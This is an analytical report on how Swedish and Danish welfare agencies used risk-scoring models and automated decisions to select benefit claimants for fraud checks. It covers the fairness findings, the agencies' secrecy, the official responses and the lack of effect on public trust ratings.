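Two Swedish agencies made mistakes comparable to those of the Dutch tax administration, but with far less publicity. From 2013 to 2025 the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) used a risk-scoring model to choose which parents to investigate over claims for time off with sick children, and the model wrongly selected people from some groups much more often than others. The Public Employment Service (Arbetsförmedlingen) ran software that wrongly warned or sanctioned unemployed people. It switched the software off in 2018 without telling the public, who learned of the error from the broadcaster SVT in 2019. Annual polls from before and after the news show no fall in either agency's ratings that its case would explain.

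### How the Social Insurance Agency scored parents

Swedish parents who miss work to care for a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit. About 978,000 people applied for it in 2017. When caseworkers checked a random sample of applications, they found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them.

From 2013, a model gave applicants risk scores to help the agency decide whom to check. Försäkringskassan (2025) reported to the government that it trains some of its risk profiles on past cases using supervised machine learning, as the Dutch tax administration did. It uses most of its profiles after payment, to check that someone still qualifies for a benefit. For temporary parental benefit, the agency also ran checks before paying, so a family under investigation could have to wait for its money.

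The score also affected how officials approached a file. Ordinary caseworkers handle most checks and allow for honest mistakes, while a separate control department handles suspected crimes. The applicants with the highest scores went straight to the control department. Its investigators can go through a person's social media accounts, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours, according to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024). An official still made the final decision, but in these cases started with a suspicion based only on the score.

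People inside the Swedish state objected to the practice long before journalists did. In 2016 a government committee on privacy called it citizen profiling. In 2018 the ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected this and questioned the inspectorate's methods. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people, but the agency kept using the model.

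### What the journalists found

Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, published its findings with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet on 27 November 2024, after three years of requesting documents. The agency refused nearly all the requests, arguing that the information would help fraudsters. When the reporters tested it by asking for figures already published in its annual reports, it called those confidential too. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the agency was by far the least open the newsroom had dealt with in nine countries. The reporters got their data from the inspectorate, which still had the file behind its 2018 report and released it under the freedom-of-information law.

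The file covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, with the outcome of each investigation. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had selected the other 1,047 at random. The random sample is needed to show how often people in different groups, such as low earners, make mistakes. Without it, a large number of mistakes among low earners could just mean that the agency had checked more of them.

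The reporters tested the model against six statistical definitions of fairness. The table shows the main results as ratios, so 2 means twice as high as in the comparison group. "Foreign background" means that a person or both of their parents immigrated to Sweden.

| Group (comparison group) | Chance of selection | Chance of selection for people who made no mistake | How often a selection uncovered a mistake |
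|---|---|---|---|
| Women (men) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background (Swedish background) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree (degree) | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median (above) | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence of unfairness is clearest for women. The random checks found no more mistakes by women than by men, yet the model selected women more often and was right about them slightly less often.

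The measures conflict for the other three groups. The model was right more often when it selected somebody with a foreign background than when it selected somebody with a Swedish background. An agency that mainly wants to find mistakes could call that fair, but innocent people with a foreign background could still be selected more often, as invented figures in roughly the same proportions show. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 parents with a Swedish background made a mistake, and 250 of 1,000 with a foreign background did. The model selects 20 parents with a Swedish background and is right about 8 of them, or 40%. It selects 50 with a foreign background and is right about 24, or 48%. But it also selects 26 of the 750 blameless parents with a foreign background (3.5%) and only 12 of the 800 blameless parents with a Swedish background (1.5%). Parents with a foreign background made 56% of the mistakes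 but account for 71% of the people under investigation, while many mistakes by parents with a Swedish background go unnoticed.

Lighthouse Reports found this pattern in the real data. All four groups in the table made up a larger share of the people selected than of the people who made mistakes, and the model more often missed mistakes by men, high earners, graduates and people with a Swedish background.

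The analysis is limited to data from 2017, and the agency refused to release anything newer. The reporters never saw the model or the information it used, so they could not say why it favoured some groups. They also could not examine combinations of characteristics, such as women with a foreign background. The ratios are relative, and the risk for any one parent was low because the model selected only about one applicant in 190 that year.

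### The agency's reply and its own fairness test

The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that a higher rate of wrong selection is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Human review addresses the fear that a computer might refuse somebody's benefit, but the investigation itself causes harm, including delayed payment. The reporters described parents who could not pay for basic necessities while they waited. The agency also said that its models find mistakes more accurately than random selection does. This is probably true, but more accurate models can still treat people unequally.

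After the inspectorate's criticism, the agency designed a two-step fairness test. The first step compares each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. A model fails this step if a group's share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. The agency takes the second step only if the model fails the first. This step compares the group's share of the people selected with its share of the people found to have made a mistake. If the gap is more than 10 percentage points, the model fails, and the legal department decides whether the agency may use it anyway.

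Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps, and the model passed. Only people with higher education failed step one, because their share had halved, and every group passed step two. The limits are very wide. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so a model would fail only once their share dropped to 22%, at which point it would select more than three women for every man.

The agency justified the model, and the secrecy around it, by the amount of fraud. It estimated that it wrongly pays out 1.3 billion kronor (about 113 million euros) a year in temporary parental benefit, 800 million of it because of deliberate cheating. To get the 800 million figure, it counted every application in a random sample with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating whether the parent had meant to cheat. Raising the limit to four days would cut the share of faulty applications counted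 as fraud from nearly a quarter to just over 6%. Most of the parents suspected of fraud were not shown to have committed a crime. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit and reported 1,686 to the police. The next year prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

When reporters asked Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, whether the agency should be more open, he replied, "I don't think we need to be." Six months later, Försäkringskassan listed a lack of transparency among the risks of AI in its report to the government, and warned that it could reduce public trust in the agency.

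### Withdrawal without a ruling

Amnesty International called for the agency to stop using the model at once and warned that Sweden could "sleepwalk" into a scandal like the Dutch one. Two weeks earlier, it had criticised fraud control in Denmark's benefit system on similar grounds. The Dutch comparison fits how the two agencies selected people better than it fits the consequences. The Dutch parents' ruinous debts came mainly from the all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law, while the Swedish findings concern intrusive investigations and late payments.

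In January 2025 Mixter, a Left Party member of parliament, asked the responsible minister whether she planned to act (*Försäkringskassans användning av AI*, 2025). The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry on 19 June. In its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse Reports article and asked what personal data the agency used, whom the data described, and whether the agency had assessed the risks to those people. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back.

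IMY closed the case on 18 November 2025 because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. Its two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), did not rule on whether the model was lawful. Parents whom the agency had investigated over the previous 12 years therefore did not learn from the decision whether it had treated them lawfully.

The agency gave a different reason for the withdrawal, telling Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that it had stopped using the model in order to check it against the European Union's new AI Act. It also said it now receives data on absences from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. If a parent claims a day that the employer recorded as worked, an official can ask about that day. This check compares two records of the same event instead of relying on how similar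 parents behaved in the past, so it is easier to explain and easier for a parent to contest.

### The 2026 audit of ethnic discrimination

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined how seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency and the Employment Service, guard against ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals. The auditors asked whether the agencies knew their risks, acted on them and checked the results, and concluded that the state's work was not effective. They did not review individual cases or measure how much discrimination occurs.

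All seven agencies were ready to deal with complaints, but their preventive work was mostly general training on the values of public service. They rarely analysed where in their own operations discrimination might arise, and several were unsure which personal data they could lawfully use to do so. A person who receives a decision can seldom tell whether it was discriminatory, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss most problems. For example, people selected by the risk-scoring model did not know that an algorithm had chosen them, and only a comparison of thousands of cases showed the pattern.

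The Equality Ombudsman enforces the discrimination law, but no complaint about ethnic discrimination in an agency decision had led to consequences for any of the seven agencies. The law's prohibitions also do not cover many of the agencies' decisions.

In August 2026 the Swedish government, Regeringen, accepted the auditors' main criticisms in its reply to parliament, *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (2026). It told the Ombudsman to help agencies examine the risks of ethnic discrimination, including those from AI and automated decisions, and to report by 1 March 2028. In their full report, which the government attached, the auditors warn that discrimination could undermine public trust in the agencies and the state in the long run. The concern is reasonable, but the auditors did not measure trust.

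### The Employment Service's wrong sanctions

The Employment Service's failure involved a simpler system. Swedes in certain programmes for the unemployed must report every month on what they have done to find work. The agency's software checked whether people had met their obligations and automatically issued a warning or withheld money if they had not.

Staff began to investigate the system after it failed to produce letters they expected. Their review, finished in 2018, found that between 10% and 15% of the decisions were probably wrong. The causes included website faults and problems registering reports that people had submitted by other means. The software applied a clear, fixed rule to faulty or missing data, so it punished some people who had done what the rules required.

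The number of people affected is uncertain. The agency said the system had made 500,000 automated decisions on warnings and sanctions, so an error rate of 10% to 15% gives 50,000 to 75,000 wrong ones. *Sweden*, an article by Wills for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, puts the number of people affected at up to 70,000. Fewer people probably lost a payment, because some may have received several wrong decisions and a warning does not cost anyone money.

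The agency had switched the system off in autumn 2018 and returned the work to officials, but it did not tell the public or the people affected until SVT reported the problem in 2019. It then promised to correct every wrong decision for those affected, "provided they are in contact with the Employment Service". Unemployed people therefore had to find out that a computer had made a mistake and prove it to the agency that had sanctioned them. In the same week, the agency introduced automated decisions on who could get a state-subsidised job. Three weeks earlier, it had announced that it would lay off up to 4,500 of its 13,500 staff.

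### Ratings before and after

Since 2010, the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has asked a random sample of people in Sweden how well various agencies do their job. Holmberg and Weissenbilder (2026) report the results as a balance measure in *Kvalitet i offentlig verksamhet*. The researchers deliberately avoided the word "trust" in the question because they wanted a considered judgement more than a feeling. *Förtroendebarometern 2025* (2025), a survey by the Swedish media organisation Medieakademin, asks about confidence directly. The table gives results from both surveys.

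| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Insurance Agency, SOM balance | −14 | −15 | −18 | −11 | −17 | −5 | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Social Insurance Agency, great or fairly great confidence | 24% | 22% | 20% | 19% | 21% | 26% | 31% | 29% | 29% |
| Employment Service, SOM balance | −41 | −32 | −34 | −33 | −33 | −25 | −23 | −21 | −32 |
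| Employment Service, great or fairly great confidence | 12% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 16% | 17% | 15% |

The Social Insurance Agency's balance fell by 6 points in 2024, the year of the newspaper story, only slightly more than chance would usually produce. The margin of error of the balance is 1.96 × √((*g* + *b* − (*g* − *b*)²)/*n*), where *g* is the share who rate the agency well, *b* the share who rate it badly and *n* the number of respondents. In 2023, 30% rated it well and 27% badly, and 1,651 people answered, so the margin was 1.96 × √((0.57 − 0.0009)/1,651), or 3.6 points. The margin in 2024 was about the same, which makes the margin for the change between the two years 5.2 points. The rise of 5 points in 2025 is about equal to that margin.

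The timing also rules out the story as the main cause of the fall. The SOM Institute organises its survey in much the same way each year. The 2025 survey ran from 15 September to 30 December, and a little over 60% of the final answers arrived within 30 days. If the 2024 survey followed the same pattern, most participants had answered by the middle of October, six weeks before the story appeared. The 2025 survey was the first conducted entirely after the story, and the agency's balance had gone up.

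Medieakademin's survey was better timed. It covered 2,509 people between 20 January and 2 February 2025, about two months after the story. The share with confidence in the Social Insurance Agency was 29%, the same as a year earlier. A sample of that size is probably large enough to detect a fall of five points, but perhaps not a smaller one.

For the Employment Service, the SOM balance moved from −32 in the autumn before the news to −34 in the autumn after it, a change within the margin of error of about 4.4 points. Even this small drop may be due to the unusually large share of people who had no opinion in 2018. Among people who had an opinion, the balance improved from −52 to −48, which is also within the margin. Confidence in the agency stayed at 11% or 12% from 2018 to 2020. The ratings held steady even though mass layoffs were announced at about the same time as the news.

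Much larger changes had other causes. The Social Insurance Agency's balance rose by 12 points between 2021 and 2022, when the model was still in use and Sweden had just voted in a new government. Holmberg and Weissenbilder found that changes of government affect how people rate agencies in general, and that supporters of the winning side become more positive. Such shifts can easily hide a modest reaction to a single story.

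### The reputation index and the news

A third series is the polling company Verian's reputation index, which combines questions on general impression, personal impression, trust, success and quality. *Anseendeindex Myndigheter 2024* (Orbe, 2024) reports that the Social Insurance Agency scored 3 in 2023 and 4 in 2024. The agency scored 4 again in May 2025, six months after the story, and 1 in May 2026, when the average for all agencies was 40. The three-point drop is too small to mean much, since in 2024 Verian treated a six-point fall at another agency as within its margin of error. The Employment Service scored −12, −9, −13 and −15 over the same four years.

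Swedes most often come across public agencies through the news. Half of respondents named it in 2025 (Orbe, 2025, *Anseendeindex Myndigheter 2025*), and 48% did in 2026, when only 9% named direct contact. In 2025, agencies scored an average of 64 among people who had noticed positive coverage of them and −14 among those who had noticed negative coverage. Orbe infers that reputation depends heavily on the media, but some of the gap must arise because people who already dislike an agency are more likely to notice and remember bad news about it.

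Orbe (2026), in *Anseendet i en osäker och turbulent omvärld*, adds that an agency's reputation usually returns to a more normal level within one or a few years of negative coverage. The score of the land registry, Lantmäteriet, fell from 54 to 39 in 2025 after news of serious security failures and the resignation of its director-general. It rose to 46 in 2026, regaining about half of the loss, although Orbe puts the recovery at around 70%. The central bank's score dropped from 52 to 26 between 2022 and 2023, when inflation and interest rates were high, and reached 54 in 2026.

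These recoveries seem to fit Easton's idea of a reservoir of goodwill, since both institutions had a good reputation to return to. But inflation also fell, so the central bank's rating may have improved because its results did. Orbe does not give the number of cases behind the general finding. The finding is also of little use for understanding the Social Insurance Agency and the Employment Service, which have been among the lowest in the index since 2013, because a return to normal would leave them with a poor reputation.

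### What an agency with a poor rating can still lose

The Employment Service's rating clearly had room to fall in 2019 and did not, so its stability can't be explained by people already thinking badly of the agency. Its SOM balance fell by 19 points between 2012 and 2013, from −29 to −48, and by 11 points between 2024 and 2025, well beyond the margin of error. In the later fall, the share who rated it well only slipped from 13% to 10%, while the share who rated it badly rose from 34% to 42%. Most of the loss came from people who had been neutral or had no opinion. The survey does not show what changed their minds.

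The Social Insurance Agency has more goodwill to lose. In 2025, 29% of people rated it well and about as many rated it poorly, so its balance was near zero. It still has much less goodwill to lose than the Swedish Tax Agency, which had a balance of +54 in the same survey.

Neither case is a good test of buffering or backlash, because neither agency was highly trusted beforehand. The ratings more likely held steady because the news did not reach many people or did not surprise them. One newspaper investigation is a small part of what Swedes hear about an agency in a year, whereas the Dutch scandal dominated the news for long periods and ended with the government's resignation.

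Low trust can also cause harm that trust ratings don't capture. The Employment Service corrected its mistakes only for people who got in touch, so a person who expected no help had little reason to ask and would have gone without the money. According to the audit, discrimination poses a similar problem because agencies learn about it mainly through complaints. If the people treated worst are also the least likely to complain, agencies will hear little about the most serious cases.

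### Why national averages miss the people affected

Sweden has about 8 million adults. If 70,000 of them had received a wrong warning or sanction, a sample of 1,600 adults would include about 14 such people. Even if all 14 had switched from a good rating to a bad one, the balance of good over bad ratings would have moved by less than 2 points. The Social Insurance Agency's model selected 5,082 people in 2017, or about one person in a sample of that size.

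Subgroup results add only a little evidence. In the 2025 SOM survey, the Social Insurance Agency had a balance of +21 among people who shared a household with children under 16 and −2 among everyone else. Its balance was +23 among foreign citizens, including those who were also Swedish citizens, and −2 among people with only Swedish citizenship. Women and men both gave it +1. The groups most exposed to the model therefore did not rate the agency worse than others did a year after the story. But these are large groups that include many satisfied benefit recipients, and most of their members never met an investigator. The same is true of the 84 unemployed people in the sample, who gave the Employment Service −24, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

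A better test would compare parents whom the control department investigated and cleared with similar parents it did not investigate. The agency would have to help, because only it knows who they are. It refused to tell Lighthouse Reports even how many people its models had flagged.

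## Benefit fraud control in Denmark

Denmark's national benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, also uses models to decide whose benefits to check. When Amnesty International accused it of mass surveillance and discrimination in November 2024, it rejected the criticism, whereas the Swedish Social Insurance Agency dropped its model within a year of being exposed. No minister resigned. Trust did not fall the following year in the main official survey on trust in Danish digital services, but the survey's questions do not cover fraud control.

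### How the authority links registers

Parliament created Udbetaling Danmark in 2012 to take over paying pensions, child allowances, housing benefit and other benefits from the municipalities. It pays out about 260 billion kroner (35 billion euros) a year. ATP, a self-governing pension institution founded in 1964, runs the work and has hired private companies, including the IT firm NNIT, to help develop the models.

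In 2015, after an agreement between the government and KL, the association of Danish municipalities, Udbetaling Danmark set up the Joint Data Unit to look for wrong payments on behalf of both the authority and the municipalities. Public registers share a personal identity number for every resident, the CPR number, so the unit can easily combine records on the address, family, job and income of a person and others in the household without asking them.

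Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) cites reports that Udbetaling Danmark used about 60 AI and machine-learning models in 2019. In 2023 the agency told the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, about six control systems that use AI, covering sick pay, cash assistance and other benefits. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because one system may contain several models.

People still start much of the checking. According to KL's *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025*, the Joint Data Unit supplied 33% of the 19,782 cases that municipal control units handled in 2025. The municipalities started 48% themselves, and others came from sources such as tips and the tax authorities. About a third of all the cases had a financial effect, worth 568 million kroner in total.

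### From a register to a caseworker

One check looks for pensioners who have moved abroad without telling the authority. A computer uses pensioners' data to remove the 98% whom the check does not concern, then ranks the rest by what officials call *undringsværdighed*, roughly how much a case gives them reason to wonder. Staff choose cases from the ranking and investigate them by hand. They must hear the pensioner's side before they decide, and they must explain how to appeal.

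In 2023 staff opened 351 such cases, and the authority made 36 decisions against pensioners, involving 9.2 million kroner. That is about one decision for every ten cases, although some decisions may belong to cases opened the year before. If the check covers all of Denmark's more than one million state pensioners, the 2% left after the first step are over 20,000 people, and staff investigated fewer than one in 50 of them. The ranking therefore strongly affects who is investigated, even though no computer makes the decisions. The figures do not show whether the ranking works better than chance, because they include no random sample like the Swedish agency's.

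*Udbetaling Danmark kunne undtage oplysninger fra aktindsigt for at beskytte væsentlige hensyn* (2022), an opinion by Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman, describes the machine-learning models for maternity pay, child allowance and pensions in the same way. The models rank cases for staff, who decide whether the person is entitled to the benefit.

### "Really Single" and "Model Abroad"

Some Danish benefits are higher for people who live alone, which gives couples a reason to claim they live apart. The Really Single model estimates whether someone who claims to be single actually has a partner. It looks for unusual living arrangements, using data on household size and make-up and on who has lived where.

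The documents Amnesty obtained include a chart of SHAP values, which estimate how much each input pushes a model's result up or down. Inputs on housing and residence, including a "housing score" and a score for atypical residents, had a large influence. *How We Did It*, an account of the investigation published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, lists parents with more than two children, households of several generations and older people who live with others among those most likely to stand out. A couple who live apart because one of them is disabled can also look like a couple hiding their relationship.

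Model Abroad concerns people who may be living abroad while drawing a Danish pension or child benefit. It scores the strength of a person's ties to each country. The data collected cover foreign residence, travel in and out of Denmark, marital status, number of children, property or vehicles abroad, and benefits received. According to Amnesty, the authority uses the scores to prioritise groups with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

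The score measures the strength of a person's ties only relative to those of other recipients, so somebody will always rank at the top. If the top tenth counted as strongly tied, for example, a tenth of recipients would be in that group even in a year when nobody had moved abroad. Amnesty also objected that the authority had designed the measure itself and that no outside experts had validated it.

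Foreign ties can be a sign that a pensioner lives abroad, but they are also common among immigrants who have stayed in Denmark. Innocent immigrants may therefore face more checks than other innocent people, as parents with a foreign background did in Sweden.

### Amnesty's investigation

Amnesty worked on the case from May 2022 to April 2024. It began by reviewing laws, published research and documents that journalists at Lighthouse Reports had obtained. It then held 34 interviews with officials, politicians, researchers, journalists and people affected by the system, along with two focus groups set up with a disability organisation. It also interviewed six women who had come to Denmark as refugees from Syria, Iraq and Lebanon. Finally, it gained partial access to four models through freedom-of-information requests.

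Udbetaling Danmark refused Amnesty's request for a joint audit and withheld the full code and data. Amnesty also asked for the demographic make-up and outcomes of the people the models had scored. Udbetaling Danmark replied that it did not hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrites its information on high-risk cases. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the kind of analysis that exposed the Swedish model.

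Amnesty based its conclusions about discrimination on the models' design. It argued that inputs such as citizenship and family structure can stand in for ethnicity, migration status or disability, and that a model built to find departures from the norm will reproduce the majority's idea of a normal household. It also argued that using foreign ties discriminates directly on grounds of nationality. These are good reasons to expect unequal treatment, but Amnesty could not show how unequal the results were or how many people the authority had wrongly investigated.

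One person Amnesty International interviewed compared being under investigation to "sitting at the end of the gun". Amnesty's press release *Denmark* also quotes Gitte Nielsen, who chairs a committee at a disability organisation, as saying that people with disabilities whom caseworkers question constantly often feel depressed. These accounts show that the checks can cause distress, though some of it comes from municipal caseworkers and would remain without any model. Amnesty had difficulty finding people willing to talk because many feared reprisals from the authorities. That fear is a sign of low trust, but the people who took part were not a random sample.

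### The authorities' reply

The authority's board answered in a letter to the minister of employment on 28 November 2024, with a copy to the minister for digital affairs. Udbetaling Danmark (2024) accused Amnesty of basing much of its criticism on factual errors that it knew to be errors, and responded on each of these points:

- **Data.** The unit uses nine registers from five public authorities, plus Udbetaling Danmark's own systems. It has no legal right to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, and does not use them. It does use citizenship, which is not sensitive data in the legal sense.
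- **Surveillance.** The unit uses no data from social media, telephone companies, Google or private data brokers, and no electronic tracking. Its location data come from people's contact with municipalities and regions and from the population and business registers. It employs no private detectives and does not work with insurance companies.
- **Decisions.** Danish authorities may not stop or reduce a benefit automatically, so staff investigate every case that the data-driven checks produce.
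- **AI.** The unit uses machine learning but no generative AI and no models that predict behaviour. It understands and controls all the processing, so there is no "black box".
- **Proportionality.** The computer must process everyone's data in order to exclude most people from the checks. The pension check had uncovered cases worth 12.5 million kroner in 2024 by the middle of November.
- **Oversight.** The bodies that commission its work supervise it, the national appeals board and Datatilsynet follow its administration, and internal and external auditors examine it.
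- **Openness.** It had met Amnesty twice and answered two requests for documents. It had given parliament's digital committee fuller information in confidence in August 2023. Publishing more would help people evade the checks.

The board also complained that Amnesty sent it only an extract of the report in October and apparently did not use the board's corrections. The Ministry of Employment likewise disputed Amnesty's findings and defended the legal basis and supervision. Amnesty says it included the authorities' responses where relevant.

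Amnesty and the board were talking about different things on several points. Amnesty's complaint about social media covers fraud investigations in general, including those by municipalities, while the board's denial covers only the Joint Data Unit. The board is right that European data protection law does not list citizenship as a sensitive category, but this does not address Amnesty's argument that citizenship can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

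The board also denied profiling people to predict or counter their *future* behaviour. The EU's data protection regulation defines profiling more broadly, to include automated analysis of a person's present situation, such as where they probably live. Estimating whether a claimant has a partner today fits that definition.

As in Sweden, staff make the decision, but recipients still have to go through the investigation. According to Amnesty, Danish administrative law does not require the authority to tell them that an algorithm started the case, so they cannot contest the selection.

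### Does the system amount to social scoring?

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk, bans social scoring in Article 5. The ban applies when a system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics and the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

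Amnesty argued that the Danish models meet these conditions because they judge trustworthiness by scoring how likely a person is to be cheating, they use personal characteristics that other authorities had recorded for other purposes, and a high score leads to an investigation. Amnesty wanted the authorities to pause the system until they could prove that it was lawful. Udbetaling Danmark answered that its checks have a clearly defined purpose, are proportionate and serve to pay benefits correctly.

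The dispute is about whether the data are relevant to the benefit. An address is evidence of whether a person lives alone, so checking a single person's supplement against it hardly takes data from an unrelated context. Foreign ties and unusual family patterns are less relevant, since most people who have them receive the right amount. The European Commission's guidelines on the banned practices, published in February 2025, similarly allow authorities to look for benefit fraud with relevant, lawfully collected data, but give the nationality of a person's spouse as an example of a characteristic with no apparent connection to fraud. The ban therefore probably does not cover the Danish system as a whole, but the use of particular inputs could be hard to defend.

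Amnesty argued that the models, if not banned, are high-risk systems under the AI Act and therefore subject to duties on risk management, data quality and transparency. In 2024 it expected those duties to apply only from August 2030. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises part of the Act. Its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency had completed its first inspections for banned practices, in sectors that included telemarketing.

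### Secrecy and the ombudsman

The strongest official criticism of Udbetaling Danmark since the report concerns secrecy. In April 2024, a journalist requested documents about the six AI systems, including an assessment of how the data processing affected people's rights. In February 2025, the ombudsman found significant errors in how the authority had handled the request (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger*, 2025).

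Before giving the assessment to a journalist, the authority added the word "can" to several headings because it considered the originals wrong. It told the journalist about the change, but the ombudsman ruled that the law gives access to documents as they are. The authority also withheld some facts. It said they were incorrect, because the official who wrote the assessment had been misinformed, and therefore irrelevant. The ombudsman objected that the authority had partly based its own judgement of the risks on those facts, and that the public could not check an authority that was free to remove its mistakes. He asked it to reconsider the request.

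Three months earlier, the board had told ministers that the unit had full insight into its data processing. Yet the document meant to protect recipients' rights described checks in ways that the authority itself called wrong, and the authority had left these errors uncorrected for ten months before the journalist asked.

The ombudsman accepted that the authority could keep the details of its models' checks secret, including which facts about other people it uses to test whether a recipient is single. He had reached the same result in the 2022 case, when a journalist argued that people need to understand how the state uses their data in order to trust it. The authority countered that the documents would amount to a manual for fraudsters. The ombudsman replied that the law does not require authorities to weigh the need for secrecy against public trust. His office also lacked the technical expertise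 to judge whether publication would help anyone evade the checks, so it could criticise the authority's assessment only in special circumstances.

### Attention moves to the municipalities

By 2026 the ombudsman was looking more widely at AI in casework. *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities' use of AI for case processing* (Folketingets Ombudsmand) lists letters to Aarhus, Copenhagen, Esbjerg, Glostrup, Hillerød and Odense, and to the ministry for digital affairs, but none to Udbetaling Danmark. In his 16 August letter to Hillerød (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Hillerød Kommunes AI-projekter*, 2026), he asked whether the municipality knows the criteria and patterns behind any machine learning it uses for control or profiling, and whether AI had caused problems in actual cases.

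Borgerrådgiveren, Copenhagen's complaints body, had been examining automation since March 2023. Its *Egen drift-undersøgelse af Beskæftigelses- og Integrationsforvaltningens anvendelse af automatiserede afgørelser mv* (2026) began with a decision that referred to a "type of benefit" without saying which one. The wording came from a standard letter used nationwide, which a computer sends when a job centre updates a case. So even when staff handle a case, the person may receive an explanation that no official wrote for them.

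Meanwhile the government was expanding the use of AI. An order of January 2026 sets rules for how municipalities may process personal data with AI in employment services. In October, Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) reported that new legislation was bringing AI into municipal casework in earnest, and that the deputy head of the social workers' union had warned about it. Datatilsynet then began examining two public authorities' use of AI, with questions about data protection and employees' rights, according to Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (2026).

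### Why the reaction was smaller than in the Netherlands

The most important difference is probably what happened to people after they were selected. Thousands of Dutch families ended up with ruinous debts. In Denmark, Amnesty documented fear, intrusive questions and a risk of discrimination, but no comparable group whom the authority had ruined by mistake. Journalists can also report on debts more easily than on a risk of discrimination.

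Danish checks can still have severe consequences. DKnyt's *Sag om bedrag ikke ordentligt undersøgt* describes a woman whose municipality decided that she was living as if married. She lost several benefits and had to repay money she had already received. The ombudsman found that the municipality had not investigated the case properly. The case began with an anonymous tip, so it isn't evidence about the models, but it shows how much can depend on a judgement about someone's household.

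Denmark may also have victims whom nobody has counted, since the Dutch affair took years to surface. Danish recipients may not learn that a model selected them, which makes it hard to complain or sue over the selection. Parliament's committee received its fullest information in confidence and could not use it in open debate.

High trust is a weaker explanation than it seems, because Danes trusted their civil service no more than the Dutch did in the OECD's 2025 survey. Danes may still think better of Udbetaling Danmark than of officials in general, but testing that would require ratings of the authority from before and after November 2024.

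Danes, however, are used to registers. The board described sharing data between authorities as a basic condition of the Danish public sector. People who expect the state to know their address and income may not be surprised to read that it compares these records. But opposition to the municipality of Gladsaxe's plan to trace vulnerable children with a model had already shown that this acceptance has limits. Lawyers and researchers had also criticised benefit control long before Amnesty did. *Udbetaling Danmarks systematiske overvågning*, a critique sent to parliament's employment committee, accepted that checks are necessary but objected that the authority kept gaining access to data without people's consent. Akhtar, Thomsen and colleagues (2021), in *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler*, examined the legal safeguards around public profiling models for the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

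Press coverage was modest, at least at first. The newspaper *Politiken*, which had early access to Amnesty's report, ran three articles and an editorial between 12 and 16 November 2024, by the board's count. This count covers only one newspaper over five days, but the Dutch scandal stayed in the news for years. Danish media also report on fraud control as a success. In *Nu klapper fælden*, an article in the tabloid *B.T.* based on a press release, Calvert (2026) reported that the municipality of Vesthimmerland had saved nearly 11 million kroner by catching cheats. Its control unit had found wrongful payments in 131 of 641 cases, but the article did not discuss the other 510. One article cannot show the tone of the whole press, but a reader of such stories would see the checks as protecting taxpayers.

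### The digital trust series

Since 2021 the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) has published figures on trust in public digital services from an annual survey by Statistics Denmark. The agency's *Tilliden til den digitale offentlige sektor 2025* (2025) gives the share of respondents who agree or strongly agree with the statement "I generally have trust in public digital solutions".

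| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 78% | 78% | 78% | 82% | 84% |

The 2025 survey had 4,015 respondents aged 15 to 89, and 4% disagreed with the statement. The margin of error is a little over one point, so the two-point rise since 2024 is close to what chance could produce, but the four-point rise the year before is larger. Trust was therefore at least as high after Amnesty's report as before it.

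The survey's introduction gives examples of what it means by digital solutions, including the login system MitID, the official mailbox Digital Post, the portal borger.dk, municipal and tax websites, and apps for driving licences and health cards. The survey statement does not mention fraud control, AI or Udbetaling Danmark. People judge digital solutions like these by whether they work, and someone can trust MitID completely while objecting to the state scoring claimants' family lives, or without ever having heard that it does. The survey therefore does not show that Danes dismissed the criticism.

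The agency also found that 87% of people who use the services say their experiences are mostly good, but only 39% find it easy to see what data the authorities hold about them. General trust thus coexists with limited insight into what Amnesty criticised.

The average also hides people for whom the services do not work. Trust was 86% among users but 58% among the 6% of the population who do not use them. Amnesty's report describes some of the obstacles. For example, some people with disabilities must share personal information with an assistant to apply for benefits.

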